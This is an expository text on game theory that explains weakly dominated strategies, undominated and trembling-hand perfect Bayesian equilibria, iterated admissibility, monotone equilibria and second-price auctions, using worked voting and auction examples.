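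An action may be dominated by a lottery over other actions. Suppose one action gives a payoff of 3 if the opponent goes left and 0 if she goes right, and a second gives 0 if she goes left and 3 if she goes right. Neither dominates a third action that always gives 1, but choosing between them by a coin toss does, because it gives 1.5 on average whichever way she goes.

No belief can make a strictly dominated action a best response, so players never choose one in equilibrium. A weakly dominated action can be a best response, but only if the player gives zero probability to every case in which the action that dominates it does better. Lizzi would have to be certain that Joanna is at B.

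### Dominance for a type

In a Bayesian game, the comparison uses interim expected utility, now written Vᵢ(aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ, tᵢ) because the others' strategies σ₋ᵢ will vary. In the definition that Palfrey and Srivastava use, aᵢ is weakly dominated for type tᵢ if there is an alternative aᵢ′ such that

Vᵢ(aᵢ′, σ₋ᵢ, tᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ, tᵢ) for every σ₋ᵢ,

with strict inequality for at least one σ₋ᵢ. A whole strategy is weakly dominated if it gives even one type a weakly dominated action. An undominated Bayesian equilibrium is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium in which no player's strategy does so.

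Chung and Ely (2002), in *Implementation with Near-Complete Information*, use the same definition but make a weaker assumption about preferences than expected utility maximisation. They assume only that if a player finds one plan at least as good as another in every circumstance she considers possible, she does not prefer the other, and that if the first plan is also strictly better in at least one of those circumstances, she strictly prefers it.

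When every type has positive probability, the ex ante and interim definitions of equilibrium agree, but the definitions of dominance differ, and the interim one excludes fewer strategies. Suppose a player has two equally likely types, and her opponent, who has only one type, goes left or right. If the player switches to a different action, her first type loses 1 against left and gains 2 against right, while her second type gains 2 against left and loses 1 against right. Switching under both types raises her ex ante payoff by 0.5 against either action, so never switching is strictly dominated ex ante. At the interim stage, neither type's original action is dominated, because each type would lose by switching against one of the opponent's actions.

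In the three-voter example, a vote matters only when the other two voters split. A voter who prefers a then gets 1 by voting a and 0 by voting b, so whatever strategies the others use, voting a instead of b raises her expected utility by the probability that they split. Voting a is therefore never worse for her, and it is strictly better if, for example, one of the others always votes a and the other always votes b. So voting b is weakly dominated for her, and by the same reasoning, voting a is weakly dominated for a voter who prefers b.

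Truthful voting is the only one of the game's three equilibria that remains when weakly dominated strategies are excluded. In the other two, everyone always votes a or everyone always votes b, which is weakly dominated for voters who prefer the other alternative. Palfrey and Srivastava consider it implausible that players would use weakly dominated strategies in this game, and they describe the condition that excludes them as mild.

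### Why beliefs drop out under private values

That argument did not depend on the probability 0.8. Under private values, an action is weakly dominated for a type in the interim sense exactly when it is weakly dominated in the ordinary game that uses that type's payoffs and ignores her beliefs.

Suppose first that aᵢ′ weakly dominates aᵢ in the ordinary sense, given the payoffs of type tᵢ. For any strategies σ₋ᵢ, the interim advantage of aᵢ′ is

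Σ p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) · [uᵢ(aᵢ′, σ₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ), tᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ), tᵢ)],

where the sum runs over the others' possible types. No bracket is negative, so the sum can't be negative either. There is also some combination of actions â₋ᵢ against which aᵢ′ is strictly better. If the others take those actions whatever their types are, every bracket equals the same positive number, and so does the sum.

For the converse, suppose that aᵢ′ weakly dominates aᵢ in the interim sense. If the others always take some fixed actions a₋ᵢ, the interim advantage equals the ordinary difference in payoffs, because the probabilities add up to 1. That difference is therefore never negative, and it is positive for some a₋ᵢ, because if it were zero for all of them, the interim advantage would be zero against every strategy.

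Chung and Ely prove the first half of this result for their more general preferences. They show that an action that is dominated when everyone knows everyone's preferences stays dominated under any prior under which each player is certain of her own preferences. A principal can therefore identify the weakly dominated messages from the agents' preferences alone, even if the agents' beliefs are correlated, mistaken or inconsistent with any common prior.

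### Voters who want what most of them favour

The proof allows uᵢ to depend on the others' actions but not on their types. In Palfrey and Srivastava's second version of the vote, uᵢ does depend on the others' types, because all three voters want whichever option most of their types favour. Each voter gets 1 if a wins and at least two voters are of type tₐ, or if b wins and at least two are of type t_b, and 0 otherwise. A voter's only evidence about which option is best is her own type.

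Suppose voter 1 has type tₐ, voter 2 votes according to her type, and voter 3 votes against hers. There are four possible combinations of the other voters' types.

| Types of voters 2 and 3 | Probability | Their votes | Option most types favour | Voter 1's utility from voting a | Voter 1's utility from voting b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t_b, t_b | 0.64 | b, a | b | 0 | 1 |
| t_b, tₐ | 0.16 | b, b | a | 0 | 0 |
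| tₐ, t_b | 0.16 | a, a | a | 1 | 1 |
| tₐ, tₐ | 0.04 | a, b | a | 1 | 0 |

Voting b gives her 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, and voting a gives her 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20. Voting b is therefore not weakly dominated, even though her own type points to a. Her vote matters only if the other two votes split. Under these strategies, a split means that voters 2 and 3 have the same type, and that type is t_b with probability 0.64/0.68, or 94 per cent.

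Whether voting b is weakly dominated for a voter of type tₐ now depends on beliefs. If each voter were of type t_b with probability 0.4 instead of 0.8, the same strategies would make voting b worse than voting a by 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20. Each of the other two voters has four pure strategies, which makes sixteen combinations. Checking them all shows that when the probability of t_b is one half or less, voting b never does better than voting a for a voter of type tₐ and sometimes does worse, so it is weakly dominated. Above one half it is not, although the ballot and the preferences are the same.

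With the original probability of 0.8, everyone always voting b is still an equilibrium, since no single vote can change the result. This equilibrium is now undominated, so the principal can't rely on voters' caution to rule it out.

A very small departure from private values can have the same effect. In an example that Chung and Ely discuss, player 1 either imposes option a or lets player 2 choose between b and c. If player 2 knows that she prefers c, choosing b is weakly dominated, because c is better for her when she gets to choose and her choice makes no difference otherwise. But suppose she thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance of a state in which she would prefer b, and that player 1 may know the state. Player 1 might impose a in the likely state and let her choose only in the unlikely one. Choosing b is better against that strategy, so it is not weakly dominated, however small the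 probability of the unlikely state.

### The argument from caution

The argument for excluding weakly dominated strategies assumes that a player maximises her expected utility given her belief about what the others will do. It also assumes that she is cautious, meaning that her belief gives positive probability to every combination of strategies the others might use. The dominating strategy is at least as good against every combination and strictly better against at least one. Because she gives every combination positive probability, the dominating strategy has strictly higher expected utility, so she will not choose the dominated one.

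The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler (2008), in *Admissibility in Games*, find it reasonable on its face, since a cautious player rules out none of the others' strategies entirely. Samuelson (1991), in *Dominated Strategies and Common Knowledge*, similarly gives the usual motivation that players should choose only safe strategies because they can't be entirely certain what an opponent will do. One source of this uncertainty is that opponents may make mistakes, a possibility that Selten's perfect equilibrium includes in its definition. Flesch, Kops and colleagues (2025), in *A general definition of perfect equilibrium*, extend that idea to games with infinitely many actions.

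In finite games the converse also holds. Every undominated strategy is a best response to some belief that gives positive probability to everything the other players might do, so caution excludes only the weakly dominated strategies. Dekel and Fudenberg (1990), in *Rational Behavior with Payoff Uncertainty*, credit this result to several earlier authors, including David Pearce and Eric van Damme.

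The proof represents each of a player's strategies, including lotteries, as a point whose coordinates are her payoffs against each combination of strategies the others might use. In a finite game these points fill a solid with flat faces. An undominated strategy lies on the part of the surface where no coordinate can rise without another falling. Because the faces are flat, each such point maximises some weighted sum of the coordinates in which every weight is positive. Dividing the weights by their total turns them into probabilities, which form the belief the theorem requires. The result needs a finite game because, if the faces were curved, some undominated points might maximise only sums in which a weight is zero. With several opponents, the belief may have to treat their choices as correlated.

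The same reasoning applies to each type in a Bayesian game. In the vote with interdependent values, a voter of type tₐ might be 99 per cent sure that voter 2 votes by type and voter 3 votes against type, and spread the remaining 1 per cent over the other combinations. She rules out no combination and still votes b. In the vote with private values, no cautious belief could lead her to vote b.

For a cautious voter, one vote is better than the other, but the difference may be tiny. A voter who prefers a and thinks the probability of a split is one in a million gains only a millionth of a unit of expected utility by voting a instead of b. Experiments could test whether people act on such small gains.

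### Caution and certainty

The main objection is that caution contradicts equilibrium. Dekel and Fudenberg point out that Nash equilibrium and its refinements describe situations where players have little or no uncertainty about strategies and correctly anticipate how the others will play. If voters are certain that everybody votes b, a split is impossible and they lose nothing by voting b. An undominated Bayesian equilibrium seems to require a player to be certain of the others' strategies when she looks for her best responses, but to doubt them when she chooses among those responses.

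Samuelson showed how serious the conflict becomes if the players also know that everyone is cautious. In one of his examples, player 1 chooses the row, player 2 chooses the column, and player 1's payoff is listed first.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| B | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

T weakly dominates B because it does better against R and equally well against L. If player 2 knows that player 1 will avoid B for this reason, she chooses L. But if player 1 knows that player 2 will choose L, he has no reason to avoid B, since T and B are then equally good. Once B is possible, R becomes a sensible choice for player 2, which again gives player 1 a reason to avoid B.

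Samuelson assumes that each player may choose any strategy that is undominated given what the other might do, and no others. He proves that in this game such behaviour cannot be common knowledge. In another example, each player has a dominant strategy, but two different pairs of choice sets are consistent with common knowledge, and neither pair contains only the dominant strategies.

The contradiction would disappear if player 1 were allowed to exclude B without a reason. Samuelson rejects this solution because the exclusion would then be based on something other than dominance. He finds avoiding weakly dominated strategies intuitively appealing and many common-knowledge arguments counterintuitive, so he suggests that common knowledge may be the assumption to reconsider.

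Truthful voting under private values does not run into this problem. A voter who is certain that the other two vote truthfully still doesn't know their types, and she assigns probability 0.32 to their votes being split. Voting for her favourite is therefore strictly better, so knowing the others' strategies strengthens her reason to vote truthfully. Caution is needed only to rule out the equilibria in which everyone votes for the same option regardless of type.

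Brandenburger and colleagues resolve the conflict by changing what it means to be nearly certain. Their players have lexicographic beliefs, which are ordered lists of probability distributions. A player compares strategies by their expected payoffs under the first distribution, and uses the second only to break a tie, the third only if a tie remains, and so on. She is cautious if every strategy the other players could choose has positive probability under at least one distribution in the list. She "assumes" an event if she considers it infinitely more likely than its opposite, without ruling the opposite out.

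In Samuelson's game, player 1's first distribution can put probability 1 on L, and her second can put probability 1 on R. T and B have the same expected payoff under the first, but T has a higher one under the second, so she chooses T. Player 2's first distribution puts probability 1 on T, so she chooses L, although her second gives B positive probability. Both players can therefore be cautious and assume that the other is rational without contradiction.

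The same device answers the objection about equilibrium. A voter who prefers a may start from the hypothesis that the other two always vote b, in which case either vote gives her the same expected payoff. If the next hypothesis on her list gives any probability to a split between the other two, she votes a. This seems to explain satisfactorily how a player can be both cautious and confident in an equilibrium, but it requires her to be just short of certain that the others will follow it.

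### Deleting more than once

If players know that others avoid weakly dominated strategies, they may be able to rule out more of their own strategies. The natural procedure is to delete weakly dominated strategies, then delete any that are weakly dominated in the smaller game, and continue until none are left. However, the result can depend on the order of deletion. In the following game, player 1 again chooses the row.

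| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| M | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| B | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

M weakly dominates both T and B. If we delete T first, player 2 gets 1 and 0 from L against M and B, but 1 and 1 from R, so R weakly dominates L. Deleting L leaves M and B against R, and the payoffs are (2, 1) either way. If we delete B first instead, player 2 gets 1 and 1 from L against T and M, but 0 and 1 from R, so L weakly dominates R. Deleting R leaves T and M against L, and the payoffs are (1, 1) either way. If we delete T and B together, player 2 is indifferent between L and R against M, so (1, 1) and (2, 1) both remain possible.

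Hillas and Samet (2014) explain in *Weak Dominance* why strict dominance does not have this problem. A strategy that is strictly worse than an alternative against everything the others might do remains strictly worse however many of the others' strategies we delete. A weakly dominated strategy may be strictly worse in only one case, and deleting that case turns dominance into a tie. B is worse than M only against L, so B is no longer dominated once L is deleted.

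Hillas and Samet propose deleting combinations of strategies instead of whole strategies. They call a combination a "flaw" if a player in it uses a weakly dominated strategy and does strictly worse than she would with the dominating one. In the game above, the flaws are T against R and B against L. Removing them leaves T and M against L, and M and B against R, which contain no further flaws. Both (1, 1) and (2, 1) survive. Hillas and Samet prove that the order of deletion doesn't affect the result, and that the procedure captures what follows from common knowledge that no player uses a strategy that is weakly dominated given what she knows. Cubitt and Sugden propose another procedure, which deletes more than repeated strict dominance but avoids the conceptual problems of repeated weak dominance.

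Other theorists have defended repeated deletion in which each round removes every weakly dominated strategy at once. Brandenburger and colleagues prove that if a model includes a rich enough set of possible beliefs, players who assume one another's rationality to m levels use strategies that survive m + 1 rounds of deletion. But under certain conditions, no such model allows all infinitely many levels to hold together. In less rich models all the levels can hold, but players may then use strategies that repeated deletion would remove.

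Later work tries to close this gap. *A Conceptually Well-Founded Characterization of Iterated Admissibility* (2019) reports that Yang weakened the definition of assuming an event so that it could hold at every level, and that Perea obtained a justification that works even in finite models. In *Cautious Belief and Iterated Admissibility*, Catonini and De Vito (2023) use "cautious belief", which means that a player considers every strategy consistent with an event infinitely more likely than the strategies that are not. They show that, again in a sufficiently rich model, if players are cautious and rational, and cautiously believe this of each other at every level, their possible choices are exactly those that survive repeated deletion.

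De Vito (2025), in *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle*, extends the approach to games in which players move in turn. Probabilities may now be infinitesimal (positive but smaller than every positive real number), so a player can consider a strategy infinitely unlikely without ruling it out. Each player starts with a cautious belief about the others' play and keeps it until their moves contradict it. De Vito proves that this yields the same predictions as repeatedly deleting weakly dominated strategies, so deletion has a coherent basis in sequential games too.

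Coherence does not make these beliefs likely. Dekel and Fudenberg object that repeated deletion of weakly dominated strategies assumes players have no doubts about one another's payoffs. They add a small chance that a player is "crazy", meaning indifferent among all outcomes. A sane player is almost sure that the others are sane, but assigns a small probability to all of them being crazy, in which case they might do anything. That probability is enough to break a tie in either direction, so weak dominance no longer justifies deletions after the first round. Strict dominance still does, because a small enough probability cannot outweigh a definite loss. This leaves one round of deleting weakly dominated strategies, followed by repeated deletion of strictly dominated ones.

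Repeated weak deletion and Dekel and Fudenberg's procedure give very different results in a prisoner's dilemma that two players repeat a known number of times. In each period, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Repeated weak deletion removes plans to cooperate in the last period, then in the second-last, and so on back to the first, which leaves only constant defection. Dekel and Fudenberg's procedure also removes plans to cooperate in the last period, but after that it uses only strict dominance, which cannot rule out cooperation in the period before, so the unravelling stops.

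Börgers (1994), in *Weak Dominance and Approximate Common Knowledge*, derives the same procedure without relying on doubts about payoffs. He assumes that players maximise expected utility, that their beliefs give positive probability to everything the others might do, and that these facts are approximately common knowledge. Players satisfy these assumptions if and only if their strategies survive one round of deleting weakly dominated strategies, followed by repeated deletion of strictly dominated ones.

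The first round of deletion is therefore much easier to justify than the later ones, and an undominated Bayesian equilibrium needs only the first. That round tests every strategy against the original game, so the order of deletion cannot matter. But even the first round is justified only if each player knows her own payoffs. Dekel and Fudenberg note that if opponents may know more about a player's payoffs than she does, then under small doubts about payoffs, only the repeated deletion of strictly dominated strategies is still justified.

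## Equilibria that survive small mistakes, and when they exist

Undominated Bayesian equilibrium excludes weakly dominated actions directly. Trembling-hand perfect equilibrium reaches almost the same result by assuming that players sometimes make mistakes. Selten introduced it in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975) for games in which players move in turn, where an equilibrium may prescribe unreasonable behaviour at points that nobody expects to reach.

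Strategies are completely mixed if every type of every player takes every available action with positive probability. An equilibrium σ is perfect if some sequence of completely mixed strategies σ¹, σ², … converges to σ, and every action that σ uses is a best response to each σᵏ. Each σᵏ describes players who intend to follow σ but occasionally make mistakes, which become rarer as k grows.

In the three-voter game with private values, suppose everyone plans to vote b but votes a by mistake with probability 0.01. For a voter who prefers a, the other two votes split with probability 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198, and both go to a with probability 0.0001. Option a wins with probability 0.0199 if she votes a and 0.0001 if she votes b, so she does better by voting a. If mistakes happen once in a million votes, her advantage from voting a falls to about 0.000002, but it stays positive however rare mistakes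 become, as long as they are possible. Voting b is therefore not a best response for her to any completely mixed strategies, so the equilibrium in which everyone votes b is not perfect. Truthful voting is perfect, because voting for one's favourite is strictly better whenever a split is possible.

The same equilibrium, in which everyone votes b, survives trembles when all three voters want whichever option most of their types favour. If mistakes are equally likely for both types, a split between the other two voters gives no information about their types. A voter of type tₐ still believes with probability 0.64 that both have type t_b, so b is the better choice in 64 per cent of splits. The equilibrium is therefore perfect.

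It would fail if nearly all mistakes came from voters of type tₐ. A split would then mean that another voter almost certainly had type tₐ, so a would be the better choice. Selten's definition requires an equilibrium to survive only one pattern of vanishing mistakes. A stricter concept requires it to survive every such pattern, but Flesch and colleagues note that some games have no equilibrium that does.

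### Perfect versus undominated

In a finite game, perfect equilibria never use weakly dominated actions. This follows from the argument from caution, because completely mixed strategies give positive probability to everything the other players might do.

Perfection also rules out dominated lotteries over undominated actions. *Perfect equilibrium in games with compact action spaces* (Bajoori, Flesch and Vermeulen, 2011) gives an example with three actions. Depending on the opponent's choice, the first yields 4 or 0 and the second yields 0 or 4, respectively. The third always yields 3. None is dominated, but a coin toss between the first two yields 2 on average, which is worse than the third.

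Eric van Damme proved that the converse holds in two-player games without types, where every equilibrium in undominated strategies is perfect. If player 1's equilibrium strategy is undominated, it is a best response to some belief that gives positive probability to each of player 2's actions. Suppose player 2 follows her equilibrium strategy with probability 1 − ε and draws her action from that belief with probability ε. Player 1's strategy is a best response to both parts of this mixture, and so to the mixture itself, however small ε is. The same construction works for player 2's strategy.

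With three players, the belief that justifies a strategy may involve correlated mistakes by the opponents, whereas Selten assumes that players make mistakes independently. Suppose players 2 and 3 each have a strictly dominant action, and player 1 chooses between T and B. She gets 1 from either action if neither opponent makes a mistake. If exactly one does, she gets 1 from T and 0 from B. If both do, she gets 0 from T and 1 from B. B is undominated, so there is an undominated equilibrium in which player 1 chooses it. But if each opponent errs independently with probability 0.01, exactly one errs with probability 0.0198 and both do with probability 0.0001. T is therefore better, and it stays better as mistakes become rarer.

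In *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium* (2002), Hillas and Kohlberg still regard perfection as a reasonable expression of admissibility in simultaneous games with any number of players. They cite Jean-François Mertens's argument that perfection captures the intuitive idea of an admissible best response for players with independent beliefs about each opponent.

With private information, an undominated equilibrium can fail to be perfect even with two players. Suppose the player from the earlier example, whose two equally likely types are affected in opposite ways by switching actions, faces an opponent with one type and a strictly dominant action, "centre". Switching does not change her payoff against centre. It lowers her first type's payoff by 1 if the opponent mistakenly plays left and raises it by 2 if the opponent mistakenly plays right. For her second type, left and right are swapped.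 Not switching is undominated for both types, but it is optimal for the first only if left is at least twice as likely as right, and for the second only if left is at most half as likely as right. No positive probabilities of the two mistakes satisfy both conditions, so the equilibrium in which neither type switches is undominated but not perfect.

### When types or players tremble

Selten's paper also introduced the agent normal form, in which a separate agent chooses at each point where a player might have to move. In a Bayesian game where everyone moves once, these agents are the players' types. Mistakes can be modeled as made by each type separately, or by the player when she chooses a whole list of actions, one for each type. If every type has positive probability, both versions give the same perfect equilibria. Only one of a player's types is active in any play of the game, so her opponents'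 expected payoffs depend only on how likely each of her types is to take each action. Her list is a best response exactly when each action in it is a best response for its type.

The two versions differ when the same player may move twice. *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* (Blume and Meier, 2019) describes a game in which player 1 either makes a decision herself or hands it to player 2. A good decision gives each player a payoff of 1, and a bad one gives each 0. If player 1 expects to make a mistake with probability 0.02 and expects player 2 to make one with probability 0.01, she hands the decision over. Handing it over is part of a perfect equilibrium with separate trembles, but it is weakly dominated by keeping the decision and making it well.

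Hillas and Kohlberg report an example by Mertens in which no equilibrium is both admissible and perfect in this sense. Two players agree on the right decision and vote on which of them should make it. If both name the same person, that person decides. If each names the other, the right decision is made automatically, and if each names themselves, the decider is chosen by coin toss. The right decision gives both players a payoff of 10. A wrong one gives 0 to the player who made it and 1 to the other. In the only admissible equilibrium, both players name themselves and decide correctly. But a player does better by naming the other if they are at least as likely as the other to make a mistake, so at least one player must do so in any perfect equilibrium.

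Van Damme's quasi-perfect equilibrium avoids the problem by assuming players allow for others' mistakes but not for their own later ones. Blume and Meier let players consider their own later mistakes, but treat these as infinitely less likely than others' mistakes. They prove such an equilibrium always exists in finite games with perfect recall, meaning players never forget what they knew or did.

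### Admissibility as a requirement

In 1986 Kohlberg and Mertens made admissibility one of their conditions for a satisfactory solution concept. It was already a standard principle for individual decisions, and Kenneth Arrow called it "extremely reasonable" in 1951 (quoted in He et al.). Hillas and Kohlberg explain that, under admissibility, even strategies that nobody expects still matter for breaking ties.

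Kohlberg and Mertens also thought that a solution should depend only on the players' complete plans and the resulting payoffs. In a game that Hillas and Kohlberg discuss, player 1 can take 2 and leave player 2 with 5, or let player 2 choose between (4, 1) and (0, 0), where player 1's payoff is listed first. In one equilibrium, player 1 takes the 2 because player 2 plans to choose (0, 0). Reasoning backwards from the last move excludes this plan if the players move in turn, but not if they submit their plans simultaneously. Admissibility excludes it either way, because choosing (4, 1) is never worse for player 2 and is better if player 1 lets her choose.

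### Existence in finite games

Selten proved that every finite game with perfect recall has a perfect equilibrium. For a Bayesian game, suppose every type must take every action with probability at least ε. The fixed-point argument for Nash equilibrium still works, so this restricted game has an equilibrium. As ε shrinks to zero, some sequence of these equilibria converges. In each restricted equilibrium, a type gives an action more than the minimum probability only if that action is a best response. Any action with positive probability in the limit must therefore be a best response at every sufficiently late stage of the sequence, so the limit is a perfect equilibrium.

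Every finite Bayesian game therefore has an undominated Bayesian equilibrium, though players may have to randomise.

### A continuum of actions

When players have infinitely many actions, the only equilibrium may use weakly dominated strategies. Suppose two players each choose a number between 0 and 1. A player who chooses x when the other chooses y gets x if x is at most y/2, y − x if x is between y/2 and y, and 0 if x is y or more. The best response to any positive number is half of it, so in the only equilibrium both players choose 0. But 0 is weakly dominated by 0.1, because a player who chooses 0 always gets 0, while a player who chooses 0.1 never gets less and gets more if the other player's number is above 0.1.

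If the players could choose only whole hundredths, both choosing 0.01 would be an equilibrium, because neither could gain by switching. It would also be undominated, because 0.01 is the unique best response to 0.02. When the players can choose from a continuum, no number can take the place of 0.01, because there is no smallest positive number.

Simon and Stinchcombe (1995), in *Equilibrium Refinement for Infinite Normal-Form Games*, found that equilibrium and admissibility can conflict in this way, and proposed a weaker requirement called limit admissibility, which allows undominated strategies and limits of such strategies. In the number game, every positive number up to 0.5 is undominated because it is the unique best response to its double. Choosing 0 is a limit of these choices, so limit admissibility allows it.

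Simon and Stinchcombe also had to redefine trembles, because no strategy can give positive probability to every number in a continuum. Their trembling players give positive probability to every open set of actions, such as every interval. With high probability, players choose exact best responses in the strong version of their concept and actions close to best responses in the weak version. Under both versions, equilibria exist and are limit admissible when payoffs are continuous and the action sets are compact (for sets of numbers, bounded and including their endpoints).

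A third approach takes limits of equilibria in larger and larger finite versions of the game, but it can select the wrong action even when a player has a dominant one. In an example by Bajoori and colleagues, player 2's only dominant action is 0. If the finite versions leave out 0, she may choose 1 in all of them and therefore in the limit.

Van Damme's two-player theorem also fails with infinitely many actions. In another of their examples, player 1 chooses T or B, and B is always better for him. Player 2 can choose 1, which gives her 0, or any larger whole number k, which gives her 1/k against T and −1/k² against B. Choosing 1 is undominated and is a best response to B. But if player 1 plays T by mistake with probability 0.01, choosing 100 gives her 0.01/100 − 0.99/10,000 = 0.000001, slightly more than 0. However rare the mistake, some k gives her more than 0, so the equilibrium (B, 1)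 is not perfect. The game also includes an action ∞, the limit of the whole numbers, which always gives her 0. Choosing ∞ is part of a perfect equilibrium, although its payoffs are identical to those from choosing 1.

Bajoori and colleagues later extended perfection to general Bayesian games in *Behavioral perfect equilibrium in Bayesian games* (2016). They proved existence for an important class of these games and showed that, with continuous payoffs, almost every type uses a limit of undominated strategies. When payoffs are discontinuous, however, the standard versions of perfection can violate even limit admissibility, as Carbonell-Nicolau shows by example in *Perfect and limit admissible perfect equilibria in discontinuous games* (2011). Carbonell-Nicolau then adds limit admissibility as a separate requirement and finds conditions under which an equilibrium is both perfect and limit admissible.

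The definition that Flesch and colleagues proposed in November 2025 covers discontinuous payoffs and more kinds of mistakes. A random draw from the interval between 0 and 1 gives positive probability to every subinterval but zero probability to exactly 1, which a player might still choose by mistake. Flesch and colleagues therefore consider every collection of sets of actions to which some strategy gives positive probability. For each collection, there must be strategies close to the equilibrium that give positive probability to at least those sets, and a best response to those strategies that is also close to the equilibrium.

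This definition of perfect equilibrium agrees with Selten's when there are finitely many actions. Perfect equilibria have been proved to exist in games with continuous payoffs and compact action sets, and in another broad class in which probabilities need not be countably additive. Under a mild condition, these equilibria use only limits of undominated strategies.

### Equilibria in which higher types take higher actions

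Economists often look for monotone equilibria, in which higher types take higher actions. In an auction, for example, bidders with higher values bid at least as much as bidders with lower values. Susan Athey, David McAdams and Philip Reny proved that such equilibria exist in wide classes of games, but their theorems don't guarantee that players avoid weakly dominated actions in these equilibria.

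He and colleagues use a first-price auction to show the problem. Bidder 1's value is uniform between 0 and 5, and bidder 2's is uniform between 7 and 8. They bid whole numbers from 0 to 8, the higher bidder wins and pays her own bid, and a fair lottery breaks ties. In one equilibrium, bidder 1 always bids 5 and bidder 2 always bids 6. Bidder 1 can't profit from bidding 6 or more. Bidder 2 earns her value minus 6, which is at least as much as she would get from a tie at 5. These constant bids are monotone, since they never fall as values rise. But bidding 5 can never earn bidder 1 a profit, while bidding 0 can never lose money and earns a profit on average if bidder 2 also bids 0.

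Other games have monotone equilibria but no admissible ones. In He and colleagues' main counterexample, each player's action is a pair of digits, and one pair is higher than another if neither digit is lower and at least one is higher, so (0,1) and (1,0) are not comparable. Types are uniform between 0 and 1 but don't affect payoffs. Player 1's payoffs are as follows.

| Player 1's action | Player 2 plays (0,0) | Player 2 plays (0,1) | Player 2 plays (1,0) | Player 2 plays (1,1) |
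|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 2 | −7 | 1 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 0 | 7 | −0.5 | 0 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Player 2 never plays (1,0) or (1,1), which would lose her 100 and 50 respectively. If player 1's first digit is 0, she gets −1 from (0,0) and 1 from (0,1). If that digit is 1, she gets 7 from (0,0) and −1 from (0,1).

In one monotone equilibrium, player 1 plays (0,0) for types below 0.8 and (1,1) for the rest, while player 2 plays (0,0) for types below 0.875 and (0,1) for the rest. Player 1's expected payoff is 0.875 from every action, and player 2's is 0.6 from both actions she plays. But a coin toss between (0,1) and (1,0) weakly dominates both actions player 1 plays, since it gives the same expected payoff except against (1,0), where it gives 0.25 instead of 0.

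An admissible strategy for player 1 can therefore use only (0,1) and (1,0). Since neither is higher than the other, a monotone strategy must use just one of them for all types. If player 1 always plays (0,1), player 2 prefers (0,1), but then player 1 prefers (1,0). If player 1 always plays (1,0), player 2 prefers (0,0), but then player 1 prefers (0,1). So no admissible monotone equilibrium exists. The game does have a non-monotone admissible equilibrium, in which player 1 plays (0,1) for types below 0.8 and (1,0) for the rest, while player 2 behaves as before.

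He and colleagues prove that two stronger conditions guarantee an equilibrium that is both perfect and monotone, and hence admissible when actions are finite. Both conditions concern a player's interim expected utility V when the others use monotone strategies. The condition of increasing differences requires the gain from a higher action to be at least as large for higher types. For any actions a′ > a and types t′ > t,

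V(a′, t′) − V(a, t′) ≥ V(a′, t) − V(a, t).

Supermodularity requires the parts of a player's own action to complement each other. With pairs of digits, it means that

V((1,1), t) + V((0,0), t) ≥ V((0,1), t) + V((1,0), t).

The counterexample satisfies increasing differences, because types don't affect payoffs, but it violates supermodularity. If player 2 plays (1,0), the left side of the supermodularity inequality is 0 and the right side is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

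Supermodularity holds automatically when actions are single numbers, but increasing differences may fail. The earlier theorems use a weaker condition called single crossing, which requires that if a low type prefers a higher action to a lower one, higher types do too. In another example by He and colleagues, each player has two actions, and single crossing holds. In the only monotone equilibrium, player 2 takes the higher action for types above 0.875, which makes every type of player 1 indifferent. The gain from player 1's higher action rises with her type when player 2 takes the lower action and falls when player 2 takes the higher one, and these effects cancel exactly. If player 2 makes small mistakes, the effects no longer cancel, and player 1's low types prefer the higher action while her high types prefer the lower one, so no equilibrium is both perfect and monotone.

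He and colleagues show that a perfect monotone equilibrium exists in uniform-price auctions of several identical units if bids come from a finite list, types are independent and bidders are risk-neutral (they care only about expected profit). It can fail to exist if types are correlated or if even one bidder is risk-averse. In their risk-aversion example, one bidder's utility stops rising once profit reaches 4.5.

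They also prove existence for first-price auctions, auctions in which losers pay too, and price competition between firms, all with a continuum of actions. Payoffs in these games jump at ties, so the proof needs further assumptions. One is that types are affiliated, meaning roughly that a high type for one player makes high types for the others more likely.

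## Auctions with equilibria in weakly dominated bids

In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids for an item, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. William Vickrey introduced this format in 1961, so economists also call it the Vickrey auction. With private values, bidding one's true value weakly dominates every other bid. Yet the auction has many equilibria in which bidders make weakly dominated bids.

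To see why truthful bidding is weakly dominant, let v be a bidder's value and p the highest rival bid. She gets v − p if she wins and 0 if she loses, so her bid affects whether she wins but not the price she pays for winning. The table compares a bid of v with a lower bid L and a higher bid H.

| Highest rival bid p | Payoff from bidding L | Payoff from bidding v | Payoff from bidding H |
|---|---|---|---|
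| Below L | v − p | v − p | v − p |
| Between L and v | 0 | v − p, a gain | v − p, a gain |
| Between v and H | 0 | 0 | v − p, a loss |
| Above H | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bidding v is never worse than bidding L or H. It is better than bidding L in the second row, where she would miss a profitable purchase, and better than bidding H in the third row, where she would win at a loss. Ties don't change this, because she gets 0 whether she wins or not if p equals v, and a tie at L or H can only hurt a bidder who bids that amount. Since values are private, the argument holds whatever she believes about the other bidders. Truthful bidding is therefore the only equilibrium in undominated strategies.

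### An equilibrium with no revenue

Suppose two bidders have independent values, uniform between 0 and 1. Bidder 1 always bids 1 and bidder 2 always bids 0. Bidder 1 wins every time and pays nothing, so she can't do better. Bidder 2 could win only by paying 1, which is at least as much as the item is worth to him. Neither gains by switching, so this is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

The seller's revenue is 0. Under truthful bidding it would be the lower of the two values, which is 1/3 on average. Bidder 1 wins regardless of her value, so the winner's expected value is 1/2. Under truthful bidding the bidder with the higher value would win, and the winner's expected value would be 2/3. Bidder 1's expected profit rises from 1/6 to 1/2 and bidder 2's falls from 1/6 to 0, so their combined expected profit rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

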